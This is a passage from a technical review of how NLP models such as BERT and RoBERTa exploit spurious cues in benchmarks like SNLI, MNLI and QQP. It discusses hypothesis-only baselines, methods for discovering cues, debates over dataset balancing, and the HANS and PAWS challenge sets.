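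The earlier study used 64 artificial languages and could not represent two of the six possible orders of subject, verb and object. El-Naggar and colleagues used a more expressive grammar to make 96 languages that covered all six orders, and added a type of relative clause. Transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and its successors, showed a clearer preference for languages that place the verb late, as Japanese does. An interaction between verb position and relative clauses that the earlier study reported disappeared. The new languages differ from the old ones in several ways, including the loss of subject-verb agreement, so it is unclear which change caused these results.

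The Transformers' preference also reversed during training. The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and correlated it with how common each word order is among the world's languages. After five passes through the training data, the correlation was 0.25, meaning that the Transformers tended to predict common word orders less well than rare ones. By the end of training it was −0.33, meaning that they tended to predict common orders better.

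*What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026), by the same team, kept the grammars fixed and presented the shortest sentences first. When LSTMs were tested on sentences of the same lengths as in training, the difficulty of the 96 languages under this schedule was almost unrelated to their difficulty under random order (a correlation of 0.036). On sentences longer than any in training, LSTMs did better with common word orders under both schedules, with correlations of −0.33 under random order and −0.32 with short sentences first.

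Lovering et al. and Warstadt et al. used different grammars, features and measures, but both found that counterexamples weaken reliance on a cue and that the amount required depends on the features and the model. That pattern has reasonable support, but the amounts vary too widely to provide a general estimate of how many counterexamples a natural training set needs. RoBERTa-base needed 0.1% counterexamples to prefer irregular verbs to capitalisation, while the small network that had to compare the first and last numbers still failed when counterexamples were a large share of its data.

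## Shortcuts found in natural benchmarks

Researchers first have to find the cues in a natural benchmark, because nobody chose them or set their counterexample rates. For NLI, they usually start with the hypothesis-only test. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) and *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky et al., 2018) presented this test at about the same time.

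### The hypothesis-only test

The researcher deletes the premise from every training and test example, trains a new classifier on the hypotheses alone, and compares its test accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label. The same procedure, generally called a partial-input baseline, works for any task whose input has several parts. In question answering, for example, the researcher can delete the passage.

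Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple classifier that considers only which words and pairs of neighbouring words a text contains. It correctly labelled 67.0% of the hypotheses in SNLI's test set, and 53.9% and 52.3% of those in MNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have been correct for about 35% of each set.

The clues come from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowdworkers read an image caption and had to write three new sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The table shows the three sentences for the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock".

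| Label | Hypothesis | Writing habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Leave out gender and make the number vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Negate something |

The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample entailment for dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words that most strongly indicate entailment in SNLI. Word pairs can be even stronger clues. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* counts 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all in contradictions. Length is also a clue. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12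 words are neutral, because adding a purpose or a detail makes a sentence longer.

Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with a recurrent neural network. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table gives test accuracy for five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
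| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them to fit a label | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| SPR | A program filled templates from linguistic annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words with supposed paraphrases | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| SICK | Rules rewrote existing sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a right or wrong noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Crowdworkers are therefore not the only source of such clues. On SPR, the classifier without premises beat the best published result (80.6%) for models that had them. In FN+, some of the non-entailed hypotheses are bad English, such as "That is the way the system creations", and a model can reject those without knowing the premise. Poliak and colleagues add that a hypothesis can be implausible in itself, and that using world knowledge to reject it might be a legitimate part of understanding language.

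### Interpreting high and low scores

The score depends on the classifier as well as on the data. On SNLI, using hypotheses alone, fastText, a word counter, reached 67.0%, Poliak and colleagues' network 69.0%, and BERT 70.1%. ELECTRA-Small, a newer pre-trained model, reached only the 61.6% mentioned earlier. Because the dataset is the same, its lower score doesn't show that the clues have weakened. Each score is only a lower bound on how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels. Researchers still train hypothesis-only models; for example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses ELECTRA.

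A high score from a partial-input baseline proves that a cue exists, but a model that also has the premise may not use it. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger with asking in 2022 whether models use such cues, and with proposing edited examples to test this. Their view, stated in their paper's title, is that partial-input baselines show that NLI models "can ignore context, but they don't".

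Gururangan and colleagues tried to measure how much models use clues in the hypothesis by splitting each test set. They called a pair "Easy" if fastText labeled it correctly from the hypothesis alone and "Hard" if it did not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy pairs and 72.7% on its Hard ones, and the researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on these clues. The gap is consistent with that, but Hard pairs may be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still more than twice what guessing would give. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists two checks that are more direct: testing on new examples that break the cue, and testing on examples from annotators who wrote none of the training data.

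Training only on the Hard pairs does not solve the problem either. If a researcher removes every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no", the remaining hypotheses with that word are all neutral or entailed, so "no" becomes a cue for those labels instead.

A dataset can still contain shortcuts when a partial-input baseline scores low on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with datasets that are trivial to solve even though these baselines score low on them. In one dataset, a code word is added to each premise and another to each hypothesis. The two code words together determine the label, as shown in the table.

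| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **Premise has E** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. A model that uses both code words can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

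To look for something similar in real data, Feng and colleagues gave BERT each SNLI hypothesis and the last noun of its premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, removing 15% of the errors. In one pair, a boy smiles at a camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". BERT wrongly chose entailment from the hypothesis alone, but chose contradiction when also given the word "camera". Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because nobody would say that a camera contradicts a crying boy. But people tend to smile at cameras, so part of the gain may come from real knowledge of the world.

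Poliak and colleagues' classifier did not beat the baseline on SICK, but the dataset may still contain shortcuts. Gururangan and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that word overlap and negation are highly predictive of its labels.

### Searching for patterns with a grammar

A hypothesis-only score doesn't show which cues produced it. Counting words can identify only cues that are single words or short phrases. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2022) searched for patterns that span both the premise and the hypothesis.

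They used a synchronous grammar, a set of rules that builds the two sentences of a pair together. Each end point of the resulting tree is a pair of aligned words, such as man/woman, or a word aligned with nothing where one sentence adds or drops something. The method has these steps:

1. Fit the probabilities of the rules to about 65,000 training pairs, without their labels, so that the grammar makes those pairs as likely as possible.
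2. Find the most probable tree for each pair and list all its complete subtrees.
3. Rank the subtrees by mutual information with the label, meaning how much the presence or absence of a subtree reduces uncertainty about the label.
4. Group the top subtrees by the grammar symbol they grow from, which puts standing/sitting and walking/running in one group.

The researchers then trained BERT on the same data. For each pattern, they compared BERT's accuracy on validation pairs that have the pattern's usual label with its accuracy on counterexamples.

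| Pattern | Training pairs | Usual label | BERT, usual label | BERT, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI: opposite verb (standing/sitting) | 695 | Contradiction, 92.6% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| SNLI: opposite subject (man/woman) | 1,235 | Contradiction, 91.1% | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| SNLI: added adjective | 1,945 | Neutral, 72.1% | 94.4% | 69.2% |
| QQP: shared discussion topic (new year, world war) | 2,179 | Paraphrase, 82.9% | 98.4% | 56.9% |
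| QQP: deleted word | 21,299 | Not paraphrase, 61.6% | 85.4% | 86.8% |

Friedman and colleagues report a drop on counterexamples for every pattern, but the last row is an exception. Some groups are also tiny. The group for opposite verbs may contain only nine pairs, since its 55.6% equals five out of nine and RoBERTa's 66.7% equals six out of nine.

Because counterexamples may be difficult for unrelated reasons, the researchers also edited existing pairs to add a pattern while controlling the correct label. In one pair, the premise describes two black dogs splashing on a beach and the hypothesis describes the dogs playing with a ball. Changing "ball" to "white ball" should leave the pair neutral, since the colour applies only to the ball. When the added adjective was the opposite of one in the premise, as here, BERT switched to contradiction in 71.1% of the cases it had previously got right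 (standard deviation 3.8 points over three training runs). Adding an adjective to the subject of a contradiction produced errors in 45.6% of cases, and replacing the subject with a more general word, such as "person" for "man", did so in 21.8%. These rates overstate how often BERT failed on a single edited version, because a case could include several versions and counted as an error if BERT failed on any of them.

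The search is slow for long sentences, so it covered only pairs whose sentence lengths multiply to less than 225, about 80% of SNLI and 70% of QQP. The search also assumes that one tree fits both sentences, which is less plausible when they have very different structures.

### Cues as small programs

Patterns such as "the hypothesis is much longer than the premise" are awkward to express in a grammar but easy to write as a line of code. For UNMASK, the cue-finding procedure from the first section, Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o propose such lines. They showed it 5,000 MNLI pairs in batches and withheld the labels, so it could not choose patterns to match them. GPT-4o produced 625 candidates, and 172 remained after duplicates and faulty code were removed.

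Ravuru and Srivastava then ran each program on all 5,000 pairs. They eliminated weak associations using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a split this uneven between labels would arise by chance, and corrected for the large number of tests. Of the patterns that also passed on a separate part of the data, they kept the ten with the highest combined score for strength of association, coverage and precision.

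Before generating any edits, they checked each trained model on counterexamples. A pattern went on to the editing stage if the model chose the pattern's usual label more often on these counterexamples than on pairs without the pattern. GPT-4o made the edits, and Qwen3-32B, a model from another company, checked them. A model counted as using a pattern if removing the pattern lowered the probability of its usual label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop was statistically significant.

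The table lists five of the ten patterns. Each change is a mean and standard deviation over three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. The changes appear to be for BERT, because RoBERTa's changes were under 3 points for the patterns that only BERT used.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 ± 3.2 | Both models |
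| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 ± 2.8 | Both models |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 ± 1.7 | Both models |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 ± 1.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 ± 1.8 | Neither |

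(The odds ratio of 2.86 belongs to a set of 21 negation words. The paper's introduction gives it for "never" alone.)

The verdicts for each model were the same with all three seeds, which is good evidence that they do not depend on random variation between fine-tuning runs. The seeds changed only the training of the classifiers, so this agreement is not evidence that a second search would find the same ten patterns.

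Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row to mean that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is true, but this example is weak evidence for it. BERT's average change on this pattern was 7.4 points, which is larger than its change on some patterns that passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so it probably failed because there were too few examples for a significant result.

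Ravuru and Srivastava also used the discovered patterns to retrain BERT with less weight on training pairs solvable from cues alone, which raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0% ± 4.4.

Results on other tasks are harder to interpret. On film reviews, the procedure confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test, all of them lists of words such as "awesome" or "worst", and the average change was under 1 point. But the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so other words presumably still conveyed it. BERT did not depend on the listed words, but it may still have relied on other words of praise and blame. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the procedure confirmed all ten patterns. The strongest was the presence of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", though an insult seems a fair reason to call a comment toxic.

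### A failure that appeared only on a second dataset

An audit of one dataset can also miss how much a cue matters. Haroon tried to measure the effect of length in the first Urdu fake-news corpus by cutting every article to 50 words and retraining. F1 fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the test did not reveal that the model fails almost completely on the second corpus. A model trained on the second corpus, where lengths are balanced, scored an F1 of 0.771 on the first.

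The 50-word limit was a weak control for length. Real articles average 35 words, so many remained shorter than the truncated fake ones, and a model could still use length to tell them apart.

Haroon found similar collapses elsewhere, but length explains them less well. A model trained on WELFake, an English fake-news collection, scored 0.986 on held-out articles but gave nearly the same answer to every article in a second collection, ISOT. Fake articles in WELFake are longer on average (893 words against 679), but the model received only the first 256 tokens of each article, roughly 200 words, which removed most of that difference. In ISOT, all the real news comes from Reuters, and even a word-counting classifier scored 1.000 on held-out articles. A model trained on ISOT, which could succeed there by recognising the publisher, had an F1 of 0.251 on WELFake.

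For sarcasm, Haroon reports that a model trained on tweets collapsed on longer forum posts, and again attributes this to length. But sarcastic and other tweets in the training set have almost the same average length (13.8 and 13.7 words), so the model had almost no difference in average length to learn. Haroon also describes this run inconsistently, in one place as a repeated collapse and in another as unfinished because of a technical error. Testing on a second dataset is a good way to detect a problem, but the two datasets usually differ in too many ways to identify the cause.

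### Should any single word predict the label?

These searches all find correlations, but someone must still decide which are spurious. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose the strictest rule, which is that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language-understanding task is spurious. Under this rule, a dataset is suitable for such a task only if, for every word, the labels are equally likely among the examples that contain it.

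Gardner and colleagues give the example of "amazing" in film reviews. The word usually signals praise, but it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. The researchers accept that a system built to classify reviews accurately should exploit this correlation. But a researcher testing understanding should remove it, because otherwise a model can succeed without working out what the words mean together.

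They measure departures from the rule with a *z*-statistic. If a word occurs *n* times, *p̂* is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and *p*₀ is the expected share, then

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*)

SNLI has three labels, so *p*₀ is one third. Suppose a word occurs in 900 hypotheses and 400 of them are labeled as contradictions. The observed share is 0.444, the difference from one third is 0.111, and the square root is 0.0157, so *z* is about 7.1. The table adds two more invented words.

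| Hypotheses with the word | Contradictions | Share | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 44.4% | 0.7 |
| 900 | 400 | 44.4% | 7.1 |
| 90,000 | 30,900 | 34.3% | 6.4 |

Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a *z* of about 5. The rare word is below this threshold, but the very common word exceeds it even though its share is only one point too high. The test therefore flags many more words than a ranking by share alone would, including "for" and "to" as signs of the neutral label.

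The researchers also explain why collecting more data does not help. In a yes-or-no task, suppose a writer discards a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word appears with the label "no". The share of "yes" among the remaining examples with that word is 1/(2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.2, the share is 0.556 instead of 0.5. A larger dataset does not change this share, but makes the deviation easier to detect.

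To test whether models learn even slight correlations, they gave single-word inputs to a version of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The high group raised the label's probability by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

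### Correlation and cause

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the rule treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it, so only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense.

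Eisenstein uses a small grammar to show that a word can meet either of the two criteria without meeting the other. If 60% of sentences about pizza are positive, "pizza" predicts the label without affecting it. In the opposite case, a dataset contains equal numbers of sentences saying the food "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing". Half of the sentences with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't". Every word satisfies Gardner and colleagues' rule, although swapping "delicious" for "disappointing", or "was" for "wasn't", reverses the sentiment. Such a balance is very unlikely in practice. People say that food was delicious more often than they say it wasn't disappointing, and that alone makes "delicious" a predictor, even if the annotators are unbiased.

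A correlation is thus necessary for a feature to be spurious in the causal sense, but not sufficient. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task. For example, Friedman and colleagues' grammar method found that names such as Steven Seagal and Uwe Boll occur in 174 IMDb training reviews, of which 95.5% are negative, and that ratings such as "3 / 10" occur in 429, of which 96.8% are negative. The two correlations are almost equally strong, but changing the name should not change a review's verdict, while changing the rating does.

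Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object to the rule for a different reason. They argue that balancing single words does too little and potentially too much. Their example training set has four texts: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorise the word pairs. It will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Preventing this would require balancing pairs as well, so that "not good" was positive as often as negative, but then a model could learn nothing from the data. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the label.

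Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that people need default assumptions. Someone asked "Who is the president of the U.S.?" assumes the question is about the present, though it might be about 2019 or a television series. Balancing the data until the most likely answer is correct no more often than any other would remove this useful knowledge. These arguments count against balancing everything, but not against balancing particular features that a researcher has good reason to consider irrelevant. Schwartz and Stanovsky agree that balancing can reduce some spurious correlations and improve generalisation.

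Negation is the hardest case for NLI because it is a classic annotation artifact but also changes the meaning of a sentence. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label, such as a punctuation mark, from features that are necessary but not sufficient for it. Removing "not" from a contradiction often changes the label, so the word was necessary there. But it is not sufficient for a contradiction, because the premise may be negative too. It is reasonable to train a model to ignore punctuation, but training it to ignore negation would damage its understanding. Gardner and colleagues' rule is not appropriate for features of this second type, and neither is requiring that the label never depend on them.

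*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words are associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions, which makes them an unreliable cue. The survey also describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes a feature that shouldn't affect the label and checks that the model's answer stays the same. A sensitivity test makes a small change that reverses the correct label and checks that the answer changes too. UNMASK's edits are invariance tests because they remove the negation word but keep the relation between the sentences. They can show whether a model depends on the wording, but not whether it understands negation.

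### How often cues fail in real data

Audits of real benchmarks can measure how often a shortcut fails, which experiments with planted shortcuts have to assume. From Friedman and colleagues' counts, about 51 of 65,000 SNLI training pairs have an opposite verb but are not contradictions, a counterexample rate of 0.08%. The rate is about 0.17% for opposite subjects and about 0.6% for QQP's discussion topics. These rates are near the low end of those in the planted experiments.

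The resemblance is partly misleading because most natural pairs do not contain the pattern. Among the pairs that do, the counterexample rate is 7% for opposite verbs and 17% for discussion topics. In MSGS, where half of the training sentences have the surface feature, a 0.1% counterexample rate means the feature still predicts the correct label more than 99% of the time. Natural cues of this sort are much less reliable than planted ones, yet BERT still did badly on their counterexamples.

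These frequencies cover only the patterns that a search can express. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied their discovery stage to RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferences between chatbot answers. None of 95 candidate patterns survived in the part that tests whether answers follow precise instructions. The researchers say they cannot tell whether that part has no surface cues or has cues their programs cannot describe.

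Finding a cue also does not show why a model gave a particular answer. Natural counterexamples may be unusual in several ways at once. An edit can remove the cue, but Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it cannot keep everything else about the text the same. In a direct check of 100 edits their procedure had accepted, six had changed the correct label.

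## Test pairs built to defeat word overlap: HANS and PAWS

Natural benchmarks contain few counterexamples, so researchers also test models on challenge sets. Two of the best known, HANS for NLI and PAWS for paraphrase identification, target word overlap.

### How HANS is made

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI follow one of three heuristics. Each heuristic in the table is a special case of the one above it. The last column gives the numbers of MNLI training pairs that support and contradict each heuristic.

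| Heuristic | The premise entails any hypothesis that... | Pair on which it fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 1,274 / 72 |
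| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 1,004 / 58 |

In these counts, "entailment" is the right answer 89% of the time when every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, so the shortcut usually works. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" / "I care"), so a model can learn a separate rule about negation and keep the overlap rule. Zhang and Pavlick found a similar number of exceptions (241), but Tu and colleagues found 727, presumably because they matched words differently.

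For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. One template pairs the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" with the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran".

HANS uses nouns that go plausibly with its verbs, so that a model cannot reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd. Where a template depends on how a verb behaves, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant patterns. It has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between "neutral" and "contradiction" was often unclear for these sentences. When a model trained on MNLI answers "neutral" or "contradiction", researchers count the answer as "non-entailment".

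All 30,000 pairs in HANS have full word overlap, so a model that relies on overlap would score 100% on the entailed half and 0% on the other half. The four models that McCoy and colleagues tested came close to this, with nearly perfect scores on entailed pairs and scores below 10% on most groups of non-entailed pairs. BERT, which did best overall, got 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% on pairs that swap subject and object.

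### How PAWS is made

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) found the same problem in QQP. Only about 1,000 of its pairs contain exactly the same words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. QQP therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" differ in meaning.

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) starts from real sentences in QQP and Wikipedia. The main procedure has five steps:

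1. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation.
2. A search program fills the same sequence of labels with the sentence's own words in a new arrangement, and a language model scores how natural each candidate is.
3. The program keeps the best candidate if its log-likelihood is at most 3 below that of the original sentence. Only about 3% of source sentences yield one.
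4. Annotators read the new sentence without seeing the original, and accept, correct or reject it.
5. Five annotators judge whether the two sentences mean the same, and the researchers keep the pairs on which at least four agree.

One pair made this way is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?".

Swapping words usually changes a sentence's meaning, and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. To balance the labels, the researchers also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept the results that used nearly the same words. About 95% of the resulting pairs were paraphrases. They did not do this for the Quora questions, which the translation systems handled poorly.

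PAWS has 108,463 pairs. Most studies of models trained on QQP use the Quora part, PAWS-QQP, which has 11,988 training pairs and 677 test pairs. About 31% of PAWS-QQP pairs are paraphrases, so scores on it need a different baseline from scores on HANS. The table shows what three strategies that ignore word order would score, assuming the 677 test pairs have the same mix of labels as all of PAWS-QQP.

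| Strategy | HANS | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|
| Follow word overlap (always "yes") | 50% | about 31% |
| Guess at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always "no" | 50% | about 69% |

On PAWS-QQP, a model could thus rise from 31% to 69% simply by answering "no" more often, without learning anything about word order.

### The same models on both sets

Tu and colleagues made the closest direct comparison of the two sets. They fine-tuned the same pre-trained models on MNLI and, separately, on QQP. They also trained a BERT-base model without pre-training. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

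| Model | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS-QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, not pre-trained | 67.9% | 49.9% | 83.0% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 90.8% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 91.3% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 91.5% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 89.0% | 39.5% |

Larger models and more pre-training text helped considerably on HANS but hardly at all on PAWS-QQP. RoBERTa-large recovered 27 of the 50 points that a model relying only on word overlap would lose on HANS, but only 8 of the 69 it would lose on PAWS-QQP. A researcher who had used only HANS could have concluded that scale was solving the word-overlap problem. All five models also did worse than random guessing on PAWS-QQP. The model without pre-training beat BERT-base there, probably because its answers were noisier, not because it understood word order better.

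Tu and colleagues argue that pre-trained models learn more from the few counterexamples in the fine-tuning data, rather than extrapolating to patterns they have never seen there. The 727 such pairs in MNLI mentioned above make up 0.19% of its training set. QQP has 247 non-paraphrase pairs with the same words, or 0.07%.

To test this explanation, they removed increasing numbers of MNLI's non-entailed pairs, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models scored near chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop. This is good evidence that the gains on HANS depend on the training data. But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so most of the removed pairs had only partial overlap. The models must have learned from many pairs besides the 727 clear counterexamples.

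A second experiment better isolates the effect of the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS, which raised its PAWS-QQP score from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they retrained without 228 of QQP's non-paraphrase pairs with full word overlap, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead gave 44.3%. Most of the benefit of the extra datasets therefore depended on 228 of QQP's 364,000 pairs. Leaving out HANS lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Even 45.9% is below random guessing, so the model may have come to rely less on overlap without becoming sensitive to word order.

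Training longer also helped. Accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but accuracy on HANS kept rising until around the tenth. BERT-base learned the counterexamples more slowly than the rest of MNLI, and its training loss on them took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Stopping when held-out accuracy levels off therefore ends training before the model has learned what it can from the counterexamples.

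Performance on PAWS-QQP may have improved so little because its sentences are longer and more complex than those in HANS. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set. All models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but on PAWS-QQP they improved slowly and struggled to reach about 90% even with all the examples. PAWS-QQP sentences average 20.7 words against 9.2 for HANS, and their grammatical trees are deeper (11.4 levels against 7.5). Within PAWS-QQP, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on longer and deeper sentences. This fits Lovering and colleagues' finding that models need more counterexamples to learn a target feature when it is hard to extract.

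The comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to sentence complexity, because the two sets belong to different tasks and QQP has fewer counterexamples than MNLI. The 100% score on HANS may also exaggerate how easy it is to learn the skill HANS tests. The training and test pairs came from the same 30 templates, so a model could learn which templates yield entailment without learning why.

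Tu and colleagues had to know the shortcut to find its counterexamples. Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, found useful training pairs without that knowledge. They trained a simple model that ignores word order and noted which examples it never learned, or learned and then got wrong again. In MNLI overall, entailed pairs share more words than other pairs, but among these 63,390 "forgettable" pairs the pattern was reversed. The researchers fine-tuned BERT-base as usual, then trained it further on the forgettable pairs alone. Its HANS score rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while further training on the same number of random pairs raised it only to 63.6%. On PAWS-QQP, the method raised the score from 34.5% to 48.8%, again no better than guessing.

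### What a low score can mean

A model may score low on a challenge set because it uses the shortcut, because its training data did not distinguish the shortcut from the target, or because the test sentences are unfamiliar. The first two explanations can both be true, since one describes the rule the model learned and the other describes why it learned it.

The pattern of errors is the best evidence that models use the shortcut. A model confused by strange sentences should make mistakes in both directions, but the models of 2019 nearly always answered "entailment". McCoy and colleagues gave part of HANS to 95 crowdworkers, who erred about equally often in both directions, with 75% accuracy on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones. But every pair in HANS has full word overlap, so HANS alone cannot show whether a model relies on overlap or answers "entailment" to any short and unusual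 sentence.

Unfamiliarity probably explains some of the errors. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, although three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. Some HANS sentences mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which does not entail that the actors presented the doctors. But unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for failures on the simplest pairs, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" / "The lawyer saw the doctor". Another study had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects well enough to make verbs agree with their subjects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT most likely had the necessary grammatical information, but that MNLI did not make clear how this information bears on entailment.

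### Differences between training runs

The strongest evidence that training on MNLI does not determine whether a model relies on word overlap comes from repeating the same training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier added on top. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of models agreed on an average of 93.1% of its examples.

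On HANS's non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs, however, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks these pairs down by construction.

| Construction | Example | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. / The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
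| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Training the same pre-trained model on the same data thus produced some models that nearly always followed word overlap and others that often did not. MNLI accuracy did not distinguish the two groups. McCoy, Min and Linzen think that training can end in many different solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that which one a run reaches depends on chance. They suggest using models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that covers more constructions.

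Later work supports the idea of distinct solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a 2022 analysis of the same 100 models, which found that those that generalised and those that relied on overlap lie in separate regions of low loss. Chance does not explain the results on passive sentences, because all 100 models failed on them.

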